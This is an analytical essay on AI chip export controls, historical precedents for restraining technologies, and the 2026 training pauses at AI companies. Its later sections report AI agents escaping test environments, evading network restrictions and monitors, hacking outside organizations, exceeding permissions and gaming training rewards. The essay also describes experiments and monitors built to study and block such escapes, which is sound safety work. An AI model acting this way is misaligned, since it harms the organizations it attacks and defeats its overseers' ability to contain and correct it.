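BIS can write a rule much faster than it can catch someone breaking one. American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had diverted AI chips to China. They put it on their trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, after new press reports and complaints from lawmakers. The blacklist had not been expanded since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with the law. The Commerce Department also listed six other companies, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies diverting chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

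Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing of Megaspeed would have little effect because it omitted a designation that would extend it to chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware replied that the general rule on AI chips already covers those chips, and that officials will now refuse Megaspeed a license by default.

The allegations strengthened support in Congress for the three chip bills that negotiators have attached to the defense act. A House committee had approved one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Kasanmascheff. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in its current text on selling China the most advanced chips as permanent, while Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months. Negotiators softened the Match Act, which would now require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines already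 in China, rather than banning them from doing so.

The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement would help enforcement most. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, the export controls assume that officials can check who uses a chip after its sale and notice if someone sends it to a third country, but provide no way to do either. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips might be technically impossible, but on November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

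### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One started with reported cases of chips leaving legal supply chains. American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centers. The reported cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have not yet ruled on many of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

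Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling goes unnoticed. If investigators and journalists discover 80 percent of it, the true amount is 1.25 times what they have found, and if they discover 10 percent, it is ten times. Epoch AI considers both rates plausible, which explains much of the wide range in its estimate.

The other method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It gave a median of about 700,000 chips, compared with about 530,000 from the reported cases.

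Other estimates are similar but not independent. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a central estimate of about 140,000 chips in 2024. Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's model, and a ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 started from the same figure, so an error in CNAS's estimate could affect all three. CNAS relied partly on 132 online listings and called the sellers' stated stocks "patchy and likely unreliable".

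China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the difference, though customs data also contain errors.

Inspections can miss smuggled servers. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites reports that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. He found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when BIS tightened the rules. This suggests that stricter limits both reduced legal supply and increased the incentive to smuggle.

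Even a twentieth of the smuggled total, by Epoch AI's central estimate, is 33,000 H100-equivalents. If one developer put them in a single cluster and each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. A Chinese company that could rent those chips abroad would not need to smuggle them, and Epoch AI's estimate does not include rented chips.

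### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

How much chip controls have slowed Chinese AI developers depends on what those developers would have achieved with unrestricted chips, which nobody can observe. Supporters and critics of the controls make different assumptions about what that would have been.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that limits on chipmaking equipment have made it more expensive to produce chips in China at the scale that frontier AI needs. This implies that China would produce more chips, more cheaply, if it could freely buy the best machines. Epoch AI also points to weak software for Chinese chips, a problem the export controls did not cause. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, so restrictions on those chips should still hurt.

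Critics of the chip export controls argue that scarcity led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently, and Abiri cites a Brookings Institution article that makes this case. The argument depends on developers with plenty of chips working less hard on efficiency. But DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that developers can manage without good chips, because it used H800s, fairly advanced chips that the first version of the controls allowed. Abiri also cites a study that found no harm to innovation at thirty firms, but that does not show how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without the controls.

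Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied open-source language-model projects around major American policy announcements. Copies of Chinese projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, and copies of American ones by 0.012. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted toward methods that need less computing power. The comparison between Chinese and American projects assumes that interest in both would have changed by about the same amount without the announcements. That is doubtful, since China was already promoting open-source software, and a popular new model could have come out in the same weeks. The number of copies also indicates interest in a project, not how capable the resulting models are.

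If Jin and colleagues are right, the controls redirected Chinese AI toward open and efficient models. This could partly defeat the controls' purpose, because anyone can download an open model, and efficient methods help any developer who has few chips.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the controls could slow a developer at first and later stop doing so. Suppose they leave a Chinese developer with a third of the chips it would otherwise have had, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. The developer then stays one year behind where it would have been. Now suppose scarcity makes it work harder on efficiency, so that it cuts the computing needed to a quarter each year instead. Its efficiency then grows by an extra factor of 4/3 each year, which makes up for the missing chips after about 3.8 years (ln 3 ÷ ln(4/3)).

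Nobody has measured either number well. The *Trends in AI Supercomputers* database covers only 10 to 20 percent of China's AI computing power, and the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive. Chinese open models now trail American closed ones by only months, but they might have caught up completely without the controls, so the small gap doesn't settle whether the controls worked.

Under the November rental rule, data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until about February 17, 2027, to get a license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Some Chinese developers depend heavily on chips rented abroad, while others train mostly on chips in China. If BIS refuses most licenses and the developers that rent abroad then fall behind those that train in China, that would be a stronger sign that the controls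 slow development than anything available so far.

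## What regulation did to earlier technologies

Nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without the chip controls. For some older technologies, researchers have had a better comparison, such as a similar field that a new rule did not affect. A good comparison also helps them tell whether a rule reduced total research or moved it to other topics, places and funders.

### Limits on stem-cell funding

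In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which come from early embryos and can develop into almost any kind of cell. Scientists could spend federal money only on cell lines that already existed. States, companies and private donors could still pay for work on new lines, but a laboratory that also took federal money had to keep that work physically separate.

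*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the policy's effect by comparing citations to 16 founding papers on embryonic stem cells with citations to 51 on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy affected only stem-cell research. The study counted the American and foreign papers that cited each group each year. A general decline in America's share of world science would have shown up in both fields, so the study attributed any extra decline in American stem-cell work to the policy.

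Furman and colleagues found that American stem-cell output in 2002 and 2003 was 59 percent below the level expected from American output on RNA interference and foreign output in both fields. If output in those three comparison groups had doubled, for example, American stem-cell papers should have risen from 100 to 200, but a 59 percent shortfall would mean only 82. The shortfall averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and for 2007 alone it was no longer statistically significant.

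Researchers at the 25 leading American universities almost fully caught up after 2003, while those elsewhere caught up only in part. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on total American research over the decade. They counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells up to 2010. American scientists accounted for 34 percent of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and more than their 29 percent share of other stem-cell papers since 1999.

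Both results can be right, because Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers in the field's first five years, about 2 percent of the total. Even a steep early fall would barely change the American share for the whole period. They also report that the policy did reduce the American work it targeted, the creation of new cell lines, though such work made up less than a tenth of the field.

Stricter rules in other countries had a larger effect. In ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, laws or strong cultural norms constrained the research itself. These countries produced only 11 percent of papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 percent of other stem-cell papers. Countries with permissive rules did better. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

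The American funding limit therefore slowed stem-cell research at home for about three years and changed who did it and who paid for it. Frontier AI companies do not depend on federal research grants, so a similar limit would hardly affect them. Losing access to advanced chips would be more like the stem-cell researchers' loss of grants, but 100,000 chips are harder to replace than a grant, which a donor can cover.

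### Privacy law and phone apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports much larger effects, but its evidence is weaker. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies use personal data, took effect in May 2018. Around that time, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by 47 percent.

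The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3 percent of usage. Most of the harm that Janßen and colleagues predict comes from apps that nobody launched. The number of new apps that later reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

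The study has no real comparison group. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50 percent of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. Either the law changed the market worldwide or something else removed the apps.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, suggest that Google removed many of the missing Android apps. In December 2017, the company announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and then began its first large purge of outdated ones. About two months before the law took effect, the number of apps fell by more than 116,000 in a single day. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law. Janßen and colleagues noticed that the missing Android apps had received few updates and inferred that their developers had not wanted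 to pay for compliance, but a purge of outdated apps would produce the same pattern.

But the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, which a purge by Google does not explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law probably did discourage some new products, though these data don't show how many. It may also have redirected others slightly. The share of new apps that asked for access to sensitive information fell from about 50 percent before the law to about 44 percent afterwards, but it was already falling.

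Small developers with little revenue had to bear much of this cost. AI laws that exempt small developers should discourage fewer newcomers.

### Fuel prices and cleaner cars

The clearest statistical evidence that governments can redirect research comes from the car industry. In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues (2016) used patent data covering 80 countries and several decades. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more patents on clean technology, such as electric and hybrid cars, relative to patents on combustion engines. Because tax is part of the fuel price, governments can influence which kind of research is profitable.

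Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence, meaning that a company tended to continue with whichever technology it and others had worked on before. An invented example shows why the length of a tax then matters. Suppose clean technology is worth 60 to a carmaker and engines are worth 100, and whichever one the company works on improves by 10 percent a year. Without a tax, the company always works on engines. A tax that multiplies the value of clean technology by 1.8 raises it to 108, so the company switches. After six years, clean technology is worth 106 without the tax, so the company continues with it even if the tax ends. If the government repeals the tax after four years, clean technology is worth only 88, and the company goes back to engines.

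If the government waits five years to act, engines are worth 161, and the tax has to multiply the value of clean technology by at least 2.7 and last for 11 years. If AI research is similarly path dependent, early incentives to build controllable systems would cost less than late ones. But patents measure inventions rather than sales, and a company can patent better batteries for years while mostly selling petrol cars.

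### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when five countries had already tested a bomb. It let those five keep their weapons. The other members promised not to acquire any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963, President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991.

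Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep accounts of nuclear material and check whether about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium-235 is missing, roughly what a country needs for a first bomb. They can miss material and sites that a country does not declare. Iraq ran a secret weapons program while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Koonin adds that North Korea and Libya also evaded the system for a time.

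The treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Many countries could rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection instead of building their own bomb. Koonin argues that non-proliferation slowed the spread of the bomb but did not prevent it, and worked only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular countries.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also did little to restrain the United States and the Soviet Union, whose combined arsenals grew to more than 60,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. It is therefore a better precedent for keeping a dangerous capability from spreading than for stopping the most advanced developers from going further.

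### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Some would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and others would have put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Berg's group feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease.

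In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, ending a full pause of about seven months. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines that required stricter laboratory safeguards for riskier experiments and banned a few. The agency began relaxing the guidelines within three years.

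Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, but Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed it. They had reason to comply because only a few groups were doing such work, its leaders had signed the letter, and anyone who ignored the pause would have risked losing grants and colleagues' respect. They also had other experiments to do in the meantime.

The delay to the technology as a whole seems to have been small. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the new methods, opened in 1976, and its researchers got bacteria to make human insulin two years later. The rules changed how scientists worked, for example by encouraging them to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

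The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further and suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months in 1976 and 1977. It then allowed them under local rules and later became one of the world's largest centers of biotechnology. The pause did not drive the industry away for good, though the industry barely existed at the time.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed on a full phase-out, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and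 received money to help them switch.

CFCs were already in use worldwide, and production was around a million tonnes a year. But a small number of chemical companies made them, and they could also sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a government could not easily profit by refusing to join.

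Governments report their own production of ozone-depleting gases, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Scientists have no comparable measurement that would reveal a secret AI training run.

The Montreal Protocol ended nearly all production of the gases it covered and redirected industry toward other chemicals that did the same job, so people could keep using refrigerators. Some of these substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to limit them too.

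### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own program in 1969. It had nuclear weapons as a deterrent instead, and American officials doubted that biological weapons would be of much use in battle.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The basic methods for making biological weapons were also widespread, since any country with a vaccine industry had people who could grow dangerous microbes.

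The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization, and the whole program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the program's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992. A major power had violated the agreement for about 17 years.

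Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, the lack of inspection both hid the violation and gave people who might have doubted the program a reason to continue.

### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | What people restrained | How long | Who could check | Substitutes | Spread when restraint began |
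|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | New countries acquiring the bomb | Since 1970, with several failures | International inspectors and spy agencies | Civilian nuclear power; protection by an ally | Five countries had tested a bomb |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Certain risky experiments | About seven months, then looser rules | Colleagues, funders and journals | Other experiments | A small number of laboratories, with published methods |
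| Montreal Protocol | Production and use of CFCs | Since 1989 | Government reports and measurements of the air | Other chemicals that did the same job | Worldwide use, but fewer producers |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | Since 1975, with about 17 years of Soviet violation | Nobody with a right to inspect | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Several past programs; basic methods widespread |
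| A halt to frontier AI training | More capable general-purpose models | No such limit so far | Inspectors could find large data centers but might not know what each one trains | Existing models and narrower tools for many uses, but not for keeping a lead | A few companies, mostly in two countries, with open models months behind |

None of the four cases closely matches a halt to frontier AI. Training needs large, visible facilities, as making nuclear material does, but a trained model is as easy to copy as a published method. Few developers are at the frontier, as in recombinant DNA research in 1974, but they have far more money at stake than Berg and his colleagues had. The Montreal Protocol had the most encouraging result but is the least similar case, because CFC producers could sell substitutes to the same customers. It is more like a rule requiring safeguards on AI systems than like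 a halt.

### Missing cases and famous ones

Four well-known cases cannot show how often restraint works, because restraint is easy to miss. An idea that researchers dropped early may leave no product, company or record of why they dropped it.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that she thinks caution or ethics has slowed, including fracking, geoengineering and some vaccine research. For example, from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium linked to about 500,000 deaths a year. She also points out that almost nobody has pursued human cloning, and that countries did not need to coordinate explicitly to avoid it.

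Such a list shows that restraint happens, but not how often people tried it and failed. Grace looked for technologies that had been slowed, and the reasons some of them slowed, such as nuclear energy, are disputed. In 1973, American officials expected nuclear energy to provide more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but it provided about a fifth. Stricter safety rules raised the cost of new reactors, but so did high interest rates over long construction periods, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

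Other biases make restraint look more successful than it is. Advocates cite the Montreal Protocol more often than agreements that achieved little. Secret violations also go unrecorded until someone discovers them. If Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had survived, the Biological Weapons Convention might still look like a success.

These biases can be large. Suppose that 40 of 100 attempts at restraint succeed. If historians know of a quarter of the successes and three quarters of the failures, they see 10 successes among 55 cases, or 18 percent. If they instead know of three quarters of the successes and a quarter of the failures, they see 30 successes among 45 cases, or 67 percent. Nobody has a complete list of attempts, so a count of famous cases cannot give the probability that restraint on AI would work.

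### Reading the same cases differently

Skeptics and supporters of restraint disagree partly because they use different standards of success. Koonin concludes from past agreements that countries comply when they lose little by it and defect when they would lose more. He can point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Supporters can point to Sweden, which gave up a weapons program mostly by its own choice, and South Korea, which gave one up under American pressure. South Korea's decision also fits Koonin's account, since the pressure gave it more to lose by continuing. But it suggests that other governments can change how much a country loses by complying.

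The stem-cell studies can support either side of a similar disagreement. Skeptics can point out that the research survived by moving to private donors, state programs and other countries. Supporters of restraint can point out that American work fell well behind for three years under a policy that did not ban anything, and that countries with stricter rules stayed behind for the whole decade. Both are right about the evidence, which suggests that a national law can slow developers in that country, but not that it can slow the world if other countries welcome the work.

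The Soviet biological weapons program is strong evidence against relying on a government's word when a secret violation could bring a military advantage. It is much weaker evidence against an agreement with inspections, because the treaty it violated had none. The DNA pause shows that researchers can stop voluntarily for a few months when the leaders of a small field agree, but not that companies would stop for years while competing for customers and investors.

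Grace complains that people often treat temporary delays as worthless. The cases here support her, since several imperfect rules caused delays that lasted years. They give more support to redirecting AI, especially toward safeguards that let companies keep selling their products, than to halting it. None of them involved a long halt to a technology that was profitable, militarily important, easy to copy and without a good substitute. This doesn't prove that such a halt is impossible, but anyone who proposes one for AI needs evidence from outside these cases that it would last.

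## What has slowed AI companies so far

Since 2023, AI companies have withheld products from some countries, postponed releases and halted training. None of these delays lasted long, but they are more direct evidence about AI than the cases of stem cells and CFCs. A legal duty, fear of a future law, an accident, commercial interest or public pressure could have caused each delay, and often several of these factors were present.

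### Products that reached Europe late

Google launched its chatbot Bard in the US and UK in March 2023 but not in the EU until July. It had planned a June launch there, but Ireland's data protection regulator complained that Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Meta's AI assistant did not reach the EU until March 2025. The same regulator had asked Meta not to train on Europeans' public posts, and Meta called the resulting delay a step backwards for European innovation. When Meta withheld its image-handling models from the EU in 2024, it blamed unpredictable European regulation.

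Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act for the five-month delay to its AI features on European iPhones. It said the Act, which requires the largest platforms to open up to rivals, could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that Apple had openly admitted to avoiding competition. European Mac owners could use the English version from October 2024, and the Act covered the iPhone's software but not the Mac's, which suggests that the law, or Apple's reaction to it, caused much of the delay. Translation may explain part of it, since the features reached European iPhones at the same time as versions in several European languages.

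Privacy and competition law were the main obstacles in these cases, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect. Apple and Meta were also in disputes with European regulators, so they had a reason to blame regulation for any delay. In each case, Europeans waited for something the company had already built and was selling elsewhere. This is evidence that law can delay access to AI in one market, but not that it can delay development.

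### What the disclosure laws have changed

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The leading companies had already published such documents voluntarily, so the duty to follow them is the more important change.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Only California's attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each.

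A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which at the time included a promise to pause, as a voluntary document.

Companies disclosed many more incidents in 2026, but the law does not seem to have been the main reason. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It reviewed about 141,000 test runs and announced on July 30 that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training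 company's latest AI model*.

SB 53 may not have required these companies to report the attacks. Most of the types of incident it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state keeps incident reports confidential and does not have to publish its first summary until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how well companies are complying.

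### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have described most of their pauses themselves. The table lists the main ones.

| Company and dates | What stopped | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
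| Anthropic, several weeks, announced August 31 | Training in riskier environments; outside hacking tests and, briefly, its own | Claude models had broken into real systems during tests | Other training |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model had reached the internet through a configuration error | Security tests by its own AI agents |
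| OpenAI, September 28 | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its permissions | Work on the GPT-6.2 models, released from November 17 |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | The company had raised its safety standards | Sales of existing models |

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on a hacking test. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that an unreleased research model was the main driver of the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

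OpenAI's first response was broader than the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately.

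On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its new model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest danger level in its safety framework. A significant number of projects and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold on August 18. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's later account, says the company restarted that run on August 28.

The September pause has also ended. OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training on October 1, after 11 days. During the pause, it had AI agents attack its own defenses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that the agents escaped from closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws they used, and that none had offered an easy way to reach the internet without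 its monitors noticing.

Accounts differ on what led to this pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents that had probed government websites, whereas OpenAI blamed the research model's escape. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

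GPT-6.1 Astra's delay made customers wait only a little longer for a new model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to professional users on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-6.1 in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer and got a newer version instead.

### What Anthropic was trying to fix

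A reinforcement learning environment consists of a task and a way of scoring it. Training rewards cheating if the scoring is faulty or if a model can solve the task only by cheating. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April, the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated those only after repairing them.

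Anthropic also tested whether bad training environments could cause behavior like the summer's attacks. It trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, then put the model in simulated versions of some of the incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly. Anthropic does not think cheating fully explains the incidents, but the experiment suggests that halting riskier training targeted a real cause.

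The August pause was partly an attempt to redirect training. Anthropic used the time to build a monitor that detects and blocks escape attempts. Most of the training had resumed by August 31, though some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

Outsiders could easily have missed this pause. On August 14, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Four days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* presented OpenAI as the company that had stopped and Anthropic as the one that had not. Anthropic had probably paused some training by then, but did not announce this until the end of the month.

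The November delay is different because no incident caused it. Amodei said the company wanted more time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei considered a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

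### How much the pauses slowed development

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, that is about a fifth of a doubling, and Anthropic's six weeks is about a third of one. The next models may be delayed by more or less time than the pauses lasted. The delay is shorter if something else was also holding a model up, and researchers can use a pause to prepare a faster run. But restarting can also take longer than the pause itself, as it did for OpenAI's largest run.

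Permanent safeguards may delay companies more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models. If generating a model's attempts at tasks takes 80 percent of the computing in a reinforcement learning run, monitoring would add 16 percent to the whole run, so a 60-day run on the same chips would take almost 70 days. The August pause caused a single 14-day delay, while this monitoring would add nearly ten days to every such run.

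### Why the companies stopped

Accidents best explain the timing of most of the pauses. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been getting around network restrictions since May and that engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic that month. The engineers did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI paused training only after its agents had attacked another company. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

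Pressure from staff and the public probably contributed to the pauses. Employees of AI companies had just published their letter on pacing, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause.

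Commercial interests gave the companies reasons both to slow down and to continue. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and another attack on an outside company could have frightened customers and investors. But Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic had signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in 11 months. Commitments that large give a company a strong reason to keep using the computing it has promised to pay for.

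No statute ordered any of these pauses, so they show that a frontier developer can stop important training within days without a new law and without going out of business. Two leading companies slowed down despite the race, which is evidence against the claim that the race makes any slowdown impossible.

The August pause does not show that regulation is unnecessary, because law may have influenced it. SB 53 already required OpenAI to follow its published framework, which called for safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI does not mention this duty in its account of the pause, but its lawyers would have known about it. The government had also made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, and by August lawmakers were discussing an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Fear of such measures could have encouraged the companies to act and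 to publicize what they did.

The timing is some evidence that incidents, rather than fear of law, were the main cause of the summer pauses. Political threats had continued for months, but the pauses followed particular incidents. If fear of law had been the main cause, the companies would probably have stopped before a vote or a hearing. That fear could still have made the pauses longer or more thorough, and nobody outside the companies knows what they would have done under a less threatening government.

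The pauses are also weak evidence that companies would stop if they had more to lose by stopping. The companies chose what to halt and when to resume, and each halt lasted weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down."

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise before it has to keep it. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The third version, in effect from February 24, 2026, dropped that promise for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.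 Some defenders also thought the old rules had distorted the company's safety work.

The new policy still requires restraint while Anthropic is ahead. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the rule as a duty to delay development until the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the post's scenario, Anthropic finds serious misalignment while it has a two-month lead. Stopping would cost perhaps $2 billion a day in market value, or about $120 billion over two months, so managers look for the cheapest repair instead of stopping training at once.

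This scenario is invented, but the rule does have the weakness it illustrates. The length of the promised delay depends on how close the nearest competitor is rather than how long the safety problem takes to solve. If a rival catches up, the obligation ends even if the model is as dangerous as before.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to pause

An agreement between competitors would deal with the fear of falling behind, but it could break American antitrust law. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes such an agreement. *Coordinated Pausing* has five steps:

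1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

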